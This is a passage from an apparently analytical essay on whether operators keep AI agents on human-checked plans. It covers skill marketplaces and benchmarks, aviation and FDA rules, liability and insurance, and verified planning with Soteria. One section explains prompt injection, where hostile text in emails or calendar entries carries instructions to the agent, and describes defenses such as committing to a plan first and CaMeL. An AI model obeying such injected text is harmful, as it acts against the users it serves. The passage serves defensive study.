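But a workflow with a fixed outline can still contain steps that nobody has checked. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks, but it decides how to do each step. The refund shop's *Unusual complaint* plan similarly has a middle step that leaves the decision to the model. If most of the 16 workflows are like this, open-ended steps inside approved plans are already normal in business agents.

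A limit on the number of steps isn't a checked plan either. It gives a person a chance to catch a mistake early, but nobody has approved the sequence of steps beforehand. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of nine steps can follow 5⁹, or about two million, different sequences.

Much of the human checking happens after the agent has done its work. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to judge the output. In one case study, the agent recommends a fix for a fault in a live system, and engineers decide whether to go ahead. A shop could similarly let a model write the plans and have a clerk approve every refund. But the clerk would spend time on every request, whereas a reviewer checks a stored plan once and the agent can then use it thousands of times. The operator would therefore have more reason to drop this kind of approval as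 traffic grows.

The survey covers 2025. The researchers found many of the teams through their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Developers described their own systems, which the researchers didn't audit. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 58% to 92%.

A single survey also can't show a trend. Research prototypes took many more steps without human intervention than deployed agents did. Pan and colleagues attribute this difference to developers trying out more autonomy before settling on less for deployment, but the prototypes could equally be early versions of what operators deploy a year or two later.

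### Salesforce's scripts

At least one large vendor has added fixed controls after trying to do without them. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for building sales and customer service agents. Its paper *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes an internal agent that quizzed salespeople on new products. A model wrote and scored the questions using company documents, but it began to drift. It might base a question on a minor technical detail from a 50-page paper that no salesperson would ever need. Salesforce responded by combining the model with Agent Graph, a structural map that keeps the agent on track, and Agent Script, which adds programmed controls.

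A script of this kind can contain both plans and advice. A service agent might have to look up a customer's membership status and order history every time, but be free to interpret the request and word the reply. A person can test the lookup in advance, while the rest depends on the model. In another Salesforce article, Jayesh Govindarajan, the company's head of AI engineering, divides agents' work into creative tasks with several right answers and tasks that allow no errors and need specific steps in a precise order. One retailer's shopping agent can be creative when it recommends products but not when it answers questions about an order.

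Salesforce loosened a strict rule for its own service agent. At first the agent had only a broad instruction to be helpful, and it recommended competitors' software to Salesforce's customers. The company then forbade it to mention any other company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The final instruction was to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. This was a sensible change because the looser instruction worked better, but it removed a limit that a program could have enforced by searching each reply for product names. A similar test for the final instruction would be hard to write.

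Salesforce's recommended way of testing scripts also falls short of careful verification, because the agent acts on a script before its operator knows how well it works. Whoever writes a script has presumably read it, so it is "hand-verified" in the weakest sense. But the company advises customers not to wait for an error-free agent. It compares different scripts in live use and adjusts them, with fixed guardrails to limit the damage, and says this is six to ten times faster than traditional coding.

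Salesforce compares today's agents to interns and expects their scripts to become more flexible as the agents prove reliable. Kathy Baxter, who works on responsible AI there, would increase autonomy only with evidence that it is working, and would keep fixed limits at the point where the agent acts. Louise Barrere of the consultancy Accenture has instead seen clients give agents broad autonomy in internal pilots, then tighten controls before customers use them.

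Salesforce sells the controls along with the agents, so it benefits if customers believe that agents need scripts now and can be given more freedom later. Its account of why it added the controls is more credible than its forecast, because it includes embarrassing mistakes by its own agents.

### Millions of skills and few readers

Skills are the closest thing today to a shared plan library, and their number has grown rapidly since Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one directory, skills.sh, listed over 90,000 skills in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million across several sources in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January. These totals probably include many copies. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites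 a March study of three platforms and GitHub that found 238,180 unique skills.

Most of these skills are advice rather than plans. Li and colleagues downloaded about 767,000 of them. The typical instruction file was about two pages long, and 60% of the skills contained only this file, with no script for an agent to run.

Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in the summer of 2026. Half showed signs that they could run shell commands, which can do nearly anything the user could do on the computer. The standard format lets an author list the tools a skill uses. But in at least one major agent, listing a tool only lets the skill use it without asking the user each time, and the skill can still use unlisted tools. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

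The two marketplaces do little to make up for this. skillsmp documents an automatic security scan when a user installs a skill, while ClawHub documents no required review before publication. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), marketplaces judge software-engineering skills mainly by their own measures of safety, quality and readiness. ClawHub's checks mostly concern whether a skill is safe to reuse, not whether it will work in a new setting.

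People have probably reviewed only a small share of public skills, though a reliable figure is hard to find. Reviewing 1.55 million skills at 15 minutes each would take 387,500 hours, about a year of full-time work for 190 people, and authors would be adding more skills in the meantime.

Automatic scanning seems to catch most outright malice. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read every file in each skill and a second model judge a trial run. Their system rated 5.4% of the skills malicious or suspicious. Reviewers then read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that the system had rated clean, and found none malicious. If 2.1% of all the skills rated clean were malicious, a sample of that size would include none only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably lower.

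But a skill can do damage even if its author meant no harm. Of the 1,621 skills with a high or critical rating for exposure, meaning how much they could reach and affect, 1,306 had a clean verdict. An operator can't tell from a scan for malice whether any of these would do something the operator forbids.

Even a thorough review can become outdated. Of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency on outside software, 99% left the version of at least one package open, so an update to that package can change what an approved skill does. The Boston hospital's thyroid reminder failed in a similar way when a drug code changed in another system.

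Operators don't have to use public skills. A company with ten skills of its own can read them all in a morning, but we can't tell from public marketplace figures how many companies do this.

### When human-written skills help

Operators have more reason to maintain skills if skills improve agents' performance. Li and colleagues tested whether skills help on 87 tasks in eight fields, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour. Contributors provided skills that covered a whole class of problems and didn't contain the answer to the task. Each of 18 combinations of model and agent software attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, and a fixed program marked the results as pass or fail. The instructions never told the agent which skill to use.

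In the newest version of the benchmark, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. In an earlier version with 84 tasks, the average gain was 16.2 points.

In one task, agents had to use river records to identify measuring stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and gave the exact function calls, which raised the pass rate to 68.5%. The models could evidently do the calculation but didn't know which one hydrologists expect.

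The most useful skills were also short enough for a person to check. Skills with short or medium-length documentation raised pass rates by about 20 points. Those with the longest documentation raised them by 0.7 points, but only five tasks had skills that long.

The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill helps, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The skills they chose averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for all public skills.

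Han and colleagues started with the skills instead of the tasks. They took 98 public software engineering skills, had a model derive ten requirements from each, and compared agents with and without the skill on real software projects. Agents passed an average of 76.6% of the checks without skills and 76.9% with them, even though each requirement was about something the skill was supposed to help with.

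Only six of the 98 skills had a statistically significant effect, four of them helpful and two harmful. At a 5% significance threshold, chance would produce about five such results among 98 skills, so some of the six may be flukes. Ten requirements per skill are also too few to detect small effects. The most helpful skill, which improved results by 17.7 points, got the agent to use a standard package for reading configuration settings. Without the skill, the agent used that package in only half its runs.

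Another skill in that study did harm even though its contents were correct. The task was to put four files in a folder called "ci". Without the skill, the agent did this and passed all 16 checks. The skill included a template for nearly identical files, but the template's first line gave a different location. With the skill loaded, the agent used the template's location and failed 14 of the checks. A careful reviewer would probably have approved the skill, because the template's location is the right one in most projects.

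The two studies are compatible if skills help mainly when a model doesn't know a procedure and can't quickly discover its mistakes. Li and colleagues found the smallest gains in mathematics and software engineering. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Hugglestone and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents need less written guidance when their tools give fast, exact feedback. In 180 runs on hacking challenges, the success rate rose from 77.8% to 86.7% with the fullest documentation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They acknowledge that the study was small and that agents already did well without help.

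In this respect, refund decisions are more like the flood task than like programming, so a written policy should remain useful even to a very capable model.

Part of a skill's benefit can come from tested code. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) found that skills raised the average score on investment tasks from 0.366 to 0.528. The gain was largest on tasks such as choosing an optimal portfolio, where the skill included a validated program. Skills didn't improve scores on extracting figures from company filings. Agents without skills also lacked these programs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the written advice.

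### Skills that models write

Models do much worse when they write skills for themselves in a single attempt. Li and colleagues had three agents write skills for each task, then gave only those skills to a fresh session. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. In the investment tasks, self-written skills raised the average score by only 0.005 and doubled the typical number of tokens.

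The content of the skills was only partly to blame. For two of the agents, the researchers found that 10 of 12 runs they examined never opened the generated skills. The third agent sometimes used up its effort on writing the skill and didn't finish the task. When an agent did use its own skill, a mistake in the skill could be decisive. One skill insisted that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept that reading as well, so the instructions may have been ambiguous.)

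Self-written skills get better if the agent tests and revises them. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at ByteDance that can write tests for the code in its skills and rewrites any skill that fails them. On 75 of the benchmark's tasks, the skills it wrote raised accuracy from 47.0% to 53.4%, about half the gain from human-written skills.

In October 2026, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, reported automatically written skills that beat human ones overall. Their optimiser is an agent that improves a skill in rounds:

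1. It reads the records of earlier attempts and works out why they failed.
2. It writes one or two revised versions of the skill.
3. It runs the new versions on the task and records their scores.
4. A separate reviewer, also an AI agent, rejects any version that changes nothing of substance, that agents never load, or that is unusable.
5. The optimiser chooses which version to build on, or stops. It can try up to four versions in total.

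The instructions for this procedure are also a skill, and the optimiser had already improved them by the same method. Without that earlier round, the resulting skills scored 55.9%, slightly below the human ones.

The pass rates below come from different models and slightly different sets of tasks, so comparisons are most meaningful within a row.

| Agent and tasks | No skills | Written by people | Written by the model in one attempt | Written by the model, then tested and revised |
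|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, 87 tasks | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 in ByteDance's agent, 75 tasks | 47.0% | 59.7% | – | 53.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex, 83 tasks | 45.5% | 56.4% | 42.9% | 60.7% |

Five mathematics tasks account for 3.1 points of the optimiser's 4.3-point lead. On those tasks, its skills scored 92% and the human-written ones 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the optimised skills scored 58.7% and the human-written ones 57.4%. The human-written skills were clearly better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The comparison also favours the optimiser, because it tuned a separate skill for each task using feedback from scored attempts, while people wrote theirs for whole classes of problems.

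The optimiser's narrow win still matters because the optimiser is so much cheaper than a specialist. It reads about 8.7 million tokens to produce a skill, which would cost less than $10 at an illustrative price of a dollar per million. Few specialists would write and test a skill for that amount, so an operator might well accept slightly worse skills from the optimiser.

The optimiser needs a program that can reliably score each attempt, which the refund shop doesn't have. The shop could replay old requests and score the agent on how often it agrees with the clerks' decisions. The clerks would then supply the test instead of the skill, and any mistakes they had made would become part of the test.

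Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing optimised skills before use, because they contain code and an agent may load them without asking the user. Their own experiments relied on the automated reviewer, which checked whether a change was a genuine improvement but not whether an operator would permit everything the skill does.

### Checking gives way before authorship

The stored library itself is under the least pressure so far. People and models are quickly adding to public collections, and good skills improve an agent's results. Even researchers who want to do without human-written plans may keep a library. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a BDI agent whose model writes a plan whenever no stored plan fits. The agent saves the plan, counts how often it succeeds and fails, and periodically revises the collection. It therefore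 has a plan library in the traditional sense, though no person wrote any of the plans. With a small model, the agent answered only 9% to 13% of 53 test questions, so it is hardly a rival to existing agents.

Human authorship is weakening mainly where a program can score the results. The optimiser had its largest leads in mathematics, software engineering and media production. In finance, people still write better skills, so an operator has less reason to use the optimiser. Some research already starts without human-written skills. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the researchers remove them from the agent's view, and a model writes the first draft.

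Human checking seems to be eroding first, because it is the one task that hasn't become much faster. A model can draft a skill in minutes, but reviewing it takes a person about as long as before. Suppose a company's model drafts 12 skills a day and a manager spends two hours a day reviewing them, at 15 minutes each. She reviews eight a day, so after 20 working days, 80 skills are waiting. The company can limit the number of drafts, pay for more reviewers, leave useful skills unused, or approve some without reading them, which has no immediate downside.

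However, the evidence suggests that new agents are starting without hand-verified libraries, more than that operators are giving up libraries they had, so "erosion" may be the wrong word for much of this. Most public skills probably never had a human check, and many of the agents that developers described in 2025 may have had open-ended steps from the start. Operators who have given up a hand-verified library are harder to find. Vercel comes close, since it dropped its hand-written functions for business measures, but its agent had never been limited to checked plans.

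## What keeps agents on approved plans

The sixth premise in the argument for erosion is that no outsider will make an operator keep its plan library. Few outsiders had a reason to object when Vercel dropped its agent's hand-written functions, because the agent answers employees' questions and can't change any records. Aircraft makers and shops that issue refunds have more people to satisfy. The premise is false for the most critical aircraft software, at least for now, but much closer to true for refunds.

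### What regulators ask for

Developers of aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which does not forbid a program that works out a new plan in flight, even though aviation is a likely place to find a rule requiring fixed procedures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls the standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the agency's rules. The standard sets objectives and describes the evidence that a developer has met them. The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where its effects would be minor.

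In practice, the evidence is much easier to produce for software that people wrote. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning on aircraft, explains why. People design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it, and they can trace each piece of code to a requirement. They can't do either with a trained model. The draft therefore covers only models that learned from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards, and only up to level C. A language model that wrote plans for a level A or B function couldn't be approved under it.

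That is the strongest barrier to erosion in any of these rules, but its designers don't present it as permanent. They judge a trained model's safety by whether its performance meets set thresholds, and they plan a second edition that covers more training methods, including reinforcement learning. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, likewise asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within the conditions its developer has declared.

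The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Manufacturers normally have to submit each significant change for review. For devices that use AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes an alternative. The manufacturer submits a plan containing a list of the specific changes it intends to make, a protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA may have it seized. The FDA kept the same three parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

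Under this arrangement, FDA reviewers approve the limits and the test, and they may never see the retrained model that passes it. The agency will consider changes that software makes automatically, but it recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer could describe retraining on scans from a new type of machine that specifically, but would struggle to do so for software that composes whatever procedure a patient needs.

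Certification also makes a library harder to maintain. When a developer modifies approved aircraft software, the FAA expects an analysis of everything the change might affect and any retesting the analysis calls for. Unmodified software can often keep its original approval. If the refund shop worked under such a rule, its manager might wait years to add a plan for late wedding presents. The rule would keep generated plans out, but clerks would have to handle more customers.

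The European Union's AI Act covers many more industries. Its high-risk duties apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy, but the Act doesn't require them to fix an agent's procedures in advance. EASA has proposed detailed specifications that would apply these duties to aviation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Refunds aren't among the listed uses, so the shop would face none of these duties with or without its library.

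### Who pays when the agent is wrong

A business that no regulator supervises can still lose in court. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. According to another page on the site, customers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused the refund.

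In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

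Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot gave the misleading reply, though people often cite the case as a warning about generative AI. A person may have written the reply word for word. That would have made no difference under the tribunal's reasoning, so the ruling gives operators a reason to avoid wrong answers but no particular reason to prefer stored answers over generated ones.

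A plan library might still help a company defend itself. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and the airline offered little evidence of any kind. A company could use a dated record of who checked a plan, and against which policy, as evidence of care. But a record of thorough tests on a model might serve equally well, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

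The sum was also small, about 600 US dollars. The retailer with a million refund requests a year would prefer a clerk to a generated plan if every mistake cost that much. But most customers who get a wrong answer never bring a claim, so the average mistake probably costs far less.

Insurers could create a stronger incentive by refusing to cover generated plans. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative artificial intelligence to businesses' liability policies. The version for products and completed work, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence, which it defines as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A companion form does the same for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel.

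Neither form distinguishes between a model that writes plans and one that only chooses among approved plans. The refund agent uses a model to interpret photos of broken lamps, so an insurer might try to apply the exclusion even if people had checked every plan. The shop could reply that the harm arose from the plan and not from the model. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly and in the policyholder's favour. Jones Day is a law firm that advises policyholders, so it has a reason to be optimistic. A wrong refund is also a purely financial loss, and neither form mentions such losses.

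A much broader exclusion, from the insurer Berkley, does affect policies that cover professional mistakes. Jones Day quotes it as covering any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions. An insurer could argue that this includes even a 1985 expert system built on hand-written rules. In that case, an operator with this exclusion would not regain coverage by going back to such rules.

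Insurers have been filing with state regulators to use the standard exclusions, but Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many had adopted them. No leading court case had settled what the exclusions mean. A lawyer quoted in the article expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it.

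Several companies already sell such cover, and they mostly base it on how well a system performs. Munich Re's *aiSure* covers losses from a model's errors. It pays out if the model falls below agreed accuracy thresholds, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that one policy based on *aiSure* offers AI developers up to 15 million dollars of cover. Under the AIUC-1 scheme, auditors try to make an agent fail or leak data, and the price of insurance reflects the result (Fortune, 2025). A well-tested library might earn a discount under that scheme, but so might a well-tested model.

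Insurance of this kind may even speed up erosion. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy from a new firm, Testudo, for businesses that use other companies' models, for example in customer service. The policy was to cover financial losses that AI errors cause to third parties, without requiring a lengthy audit. With such a policy, the shop could let a model write its refund plans and pay a fixed premium instead of bearing each loss.

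### Fixing the plan before reading hostile text

Security gives operators a more specific reason to fix an agent's plan in advance. An agent reads emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. Any of these may contain instructions meant for the model, which the model may follow. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

Suppose u is a request from somebody the operator trusts, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the texts that the agent reads along the way. An ordinary agent chooses each action after seeing everything so far:

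aᵢ = f(u, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A hostile text can therefore influence every later action. If the agent instead commits to a whole plan before it reads anything else, then

(a₁, …, aₘ) = f(u),

and no x appears on the right-hand side. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. It first writes a plan with two steps, which are to read the calendar and to send the result to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can then change what the email says, but it can't add a third step or send the email to somebody else.

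Nobody needs to have written or checked that plan beforehand. The protection depends on when the agent commits to the plan, so it also covers a plan that a model wrote two seconds earlier. An assistant that takes its orders from an employee can therefore generate plans at runtime without losing this protection.

The refund shop has a harder problem, because its requests come from customers it can't trust. If a model composes a plan from a customer's message, the message itself may be hostile, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the plan early doesn't help with that. Their strictest design does help, because the model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results. This is essentially a plan library with a model choosing the entry. A dishonest customer may still get the agent to choose the wrong plan, but can't make it carry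 out a procedure that nobody wrote.

Such a design also blocks legitimate requests that the developers didn't think of. One of the researchers' case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot that handles returns and cancelled orders. If it accepts only requests that resemble a prepared list, it might refuse a partial refund for a wedding present that arrived late.

Fixing the plan early limits an agent less than that, though how much depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose almost no capability, because other people's messages should rarely determine which steps it takes. An agent that queries databases loses more, because it can no longer try another query when its first results don't answer the question.

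CaMeL is the best-known system of this type. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

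*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports that the system solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. If the large retailer lost the same seven percentage points on its 400,000 uncovered requests, 28,000 of them would go back to the clerks. At a saving of $4 each, the retailer would lose $112,000 of the $1.6 million a year it would gain from generation. Refund requests aren't AgentDojo tasks, so the real figure could be quite different.

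*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to groups of agents, also describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. A better planner can allow for more possibilities before it sees any data. As planners improve, operators who mainly fear hostile documents will have less need of a hand-written library, but those who take requests from strangers will still have a reason to keep one.

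### Repeating, auditing and guaranteeing the work

Some customers and auditors want to know in advance how an agent will do a job. In *How a structured workflow can rein in AI’s rogue agents*, Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026) recommend that a law firm review each contract in a fixed sequence of steps. A program identifies the type of contract, a model extracts the key clauses, rules compare them with the firm's policy, a model drafts a summary, and a lawyer approves it. The firm can then explain to a client how it reached its recommendation. It also knows roughly how many model calls each contract will need, whereas an unrestricted agent may make hundreds for one request.

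The authors base this recommendation on their experience and don't measure how much operators gain from it. Several steps in their workflow also use models, so the firm can predict the order of the work better than its content.

Repeatability matters most when people compare their treatment. Suppose a model offers a full refund for a broken lamp 90% of the time and a 50% refund otherwise. Two customers with identical complaints would get different offers 18% of the time (2 · 0.9 · 0.1). An agent with stored plans would make them the same offer as long as it held the same beliefs about both.

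The shop could get much of this consistency without writing the plans by hand. It could save the model's first plan for a broken lamp and reuse it for every later broken lamp, as some BDI agents already do. The customers would get equal treatment, but nobody would have checked the plan, and any mistake in it would affect all of them.

At 15 minutes per plan, an auditor would need 51 hours to read the retailer's 204 stored plans and 100,000 hours to read 400,000 generated ones. But generated plans also leave a record, so an auditor can read a random sample. It is harder to find out why the model chose a particular plan, since there may be no rule that explains the choice. This would be a bigger problem for a company that has to give reasons for its decisions, such as a lender that turns down an applicant, than for a shop.

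Service guarantees don't depend on fixed procedures either. An operator can promise that an agent will answer within 30 seconds or make fewer than one mistake in 100, and pay a penalty if it doesn't. Munich Re insures vendors' warranties of this kind.

### When a low error rate isn't enough

Most of these pressures push operators to make fewer mistakes. Courts and insurers look mainly at the harm done, and even the aviation committee defines the safety of a trained model by its performance. If generated plans become more reliable than stored ones, as Vercel believes happened with its database queries, the same pressures could push operators towards generating plans. An insurer might eventually charge more to insure an old library that nobody has retested than a good model.

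This objection works well for common, inexpensive mistakes, because an operator can count them. It works much less well for rare, severe ones. If an agent makes a certain kind of mistake with probability p per request, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an operator therefore needs a run without a single such mistake of length

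n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For the retailer's 400,000 uncovered requests a year, this gives:

| Rate to rule out | Requests needed without a mistake | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Under 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 27 days |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 7.5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | 7,500 years |

Suppose a generated plan could, very rarely, expose every customer's payment details, at a cost of $5 million. After a year without such an accident, the retailer could be confident only that the rate was below about one in 133,000 requests. At that rate, the expected harm would be $37.50 per request, far more than the $4 that generation saves. The true rate might be a thousand times lower, but it would take more than nine years without an accident to show that generation was worthwhile. The retailer would have changed its model many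 times by then, and each change would have weakened the earlier evidence.

Aviation has a more extreme version of the same problem. Its rules are meant to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flight hours, a rate nobody can confirm by flying. This is one reason DO-178C covers how developers built and checked the software as well as how it performed.

The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but hostile customers look for requests that make an agent fail. And a model's mistakes may not be independent. Munich Re warns that an AI system will keep making the same error until somebody finds and corrects it, so the first severe mistake could be repeated thousands of times.

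Stored plans can't pass this statistical test either, and a faulty plan repeats its mistake, as the hospital reminders did for years. But people can read stored plans and check what they leave out. If none of the shop's plans touches the file of payment details, no refund request will expose that file through a plan, however rare or hostile the request. Establishing this doesn't require years of observation.

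That is a good reason to restrict an agent, but the shop can get this guarantee without a hand-written library. It could deny the agent access to the file, or have a program reject any generated plan that tries to open it. A library is harder to replace when the shop can't say in advance what a program should forbid. For example, a manager who reads the plan for dealing with burning heaters may notice that it never starts a safety recall, even though nobody had thought to require one.

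## Checking generated plans instead of writing them by hand

In checked generation, a model writes the plan and a program checks it against rules written by people. A simple example is a program that rejects any generated plan that opens the file of payment details. An operator could serve the man whose lamp is late this way without paying a clerk or trusting a model unchecked. The safety property then depends on how good the rules are.

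### What the check guarantees

Under checked generation, an agent may run any plan π in the set

Allowed = { π : every possible run of π satisfies the rules φ₁, φ₂, …, φₘ }.

This set is usually infinite, so people can't read every plan in it as they can with a hand-verified library. Checked generation is therefore a form of erosion. But people have still read the m rules, and the program applies them to every plan without the lapses that fatigue can cause in human reviewers.

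The two approaches differ most when somebody has forgotten something. An agent with a plan library stops when it meets a case nobody wrote a plan for, while an agent whose generated plans are checked may do something simply because nobody wrote a rule against it. The check establishes that a plan breaks none of the written rules, but the safety property concerns what the operator would forbid.

### A late lamp in Soteria

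*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most complete systems of this kind. It uses two kinds of rule. A *tool contract* states what must be true before a tool runs and what will be true afterwards. A *policy specification* restricts which calls the agent may make and in what order. A model drafts both from the company's policy documents and tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing.

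Before the refund shop can use such a system, its manager has to decide what late customers may get. Suppose she allows up to half the price if the item arrived at least a week late. She also wants to prevent double refunds, so she adds a rule that before every repayment p, the agent must have made a payment-history lookup h that leaves room for it:

∀p : Repay. ∃h : History. h ≺ p ∧ h.order = p.order ∧ h.repaid + p.amount ≤ h.paid.

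The sign ≺ means "happened before". When the man asks for half of his $60 back, the process runs like this.

1. The model writes a plan as a *guarded transition system*, a chart of states connected by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, and a condition called a guard determines whether the agent may take it. A first draft might be:

```
LOOKUP:      order = get_order(id)        -> CHECK_LATE
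CHECK_LATE:  if order.days_late >= 7      -> REPAY
             otherwise                    -> CLERK
REPAY:       repay(id, order.price / 2)   -> CONFIRM
CONFIRM:     send_message(id)             -> DONE
```

2. Before any tool runs, an automated verifier called Dafny works out what must be true in each state. At REPAY, for example, it can assume that the lamp was at least seven days late. It uses such facts to prove that every call meets its tool's contract and that the plan can't get stuck. If the draft had paid customers whose parcels were at least seven days late and refused those under five, Dafny would have reported that a parcel six days late leads nowhere.

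3. Dafny checks the policy along every path through the chart. The draft fails, because it repays the customer without looking up the payment history. Soteria sends the model a description of the error, and the model adds the missing step. In the main experiments it could retry up to eight times.

4. During execution, a monitor compares each proposed call with the rules and with everything the agent has done so far. It blocks a call that would break a rule, and the plan then shows the agent what it could do instead. If a tool returns a result that its contract rules out, Soteria stops the task, since the proof relied on that contract.

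The man gets his $30. The same rule would let a model write plans for late birthday presents or for a customer who prefers store credit, so one decision by the manager covers many plans that nobody has to write by hand.

The manager's rule against double refunds can still allow one. For example, the agent could look up the history of the customer with the broken $60 lamp, see that the shop has repaid nothing, and repay $60. If the apology then fails to send, the agent might repay her again. The old lookup still satisfies the rule for the second payment, so Dafny and the monitor would both allow it. The manager also has to require that no other repayment on the order came between the lookup and the payment. The gift card rule published by He and colleagues has the same form. It compares a payment with the balance in some earlier lookup, but an agent could make two bookings after one lookup.

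With the extra condition, the rule does better than a proof about the agent's own beliefs, because a fresh lookup can reveal a payment whose confirmation got lost if the payment history comes from the bank.

### What the 100% score measures

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks covered airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files and documents. A simulated customer, played by the same model as the agent, made the airline and retail requests. They compared Soteria with an agent that had no guardrails, one that had a second model judge its calls, and two that checked calls against rules without making a verified plan.

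Soteria broke no rule in any task, while no alternative stayed within the rules in more than 93% of tasks. It also completed more tasks without breaking a rule, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative for each model and set of tasks. These are the results for Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models:

| Tasks | Completed with no guardrails, rules ignored | Best alternative, within the rules | Soteria, within the rules |
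|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| 114 retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| 43 file and document | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

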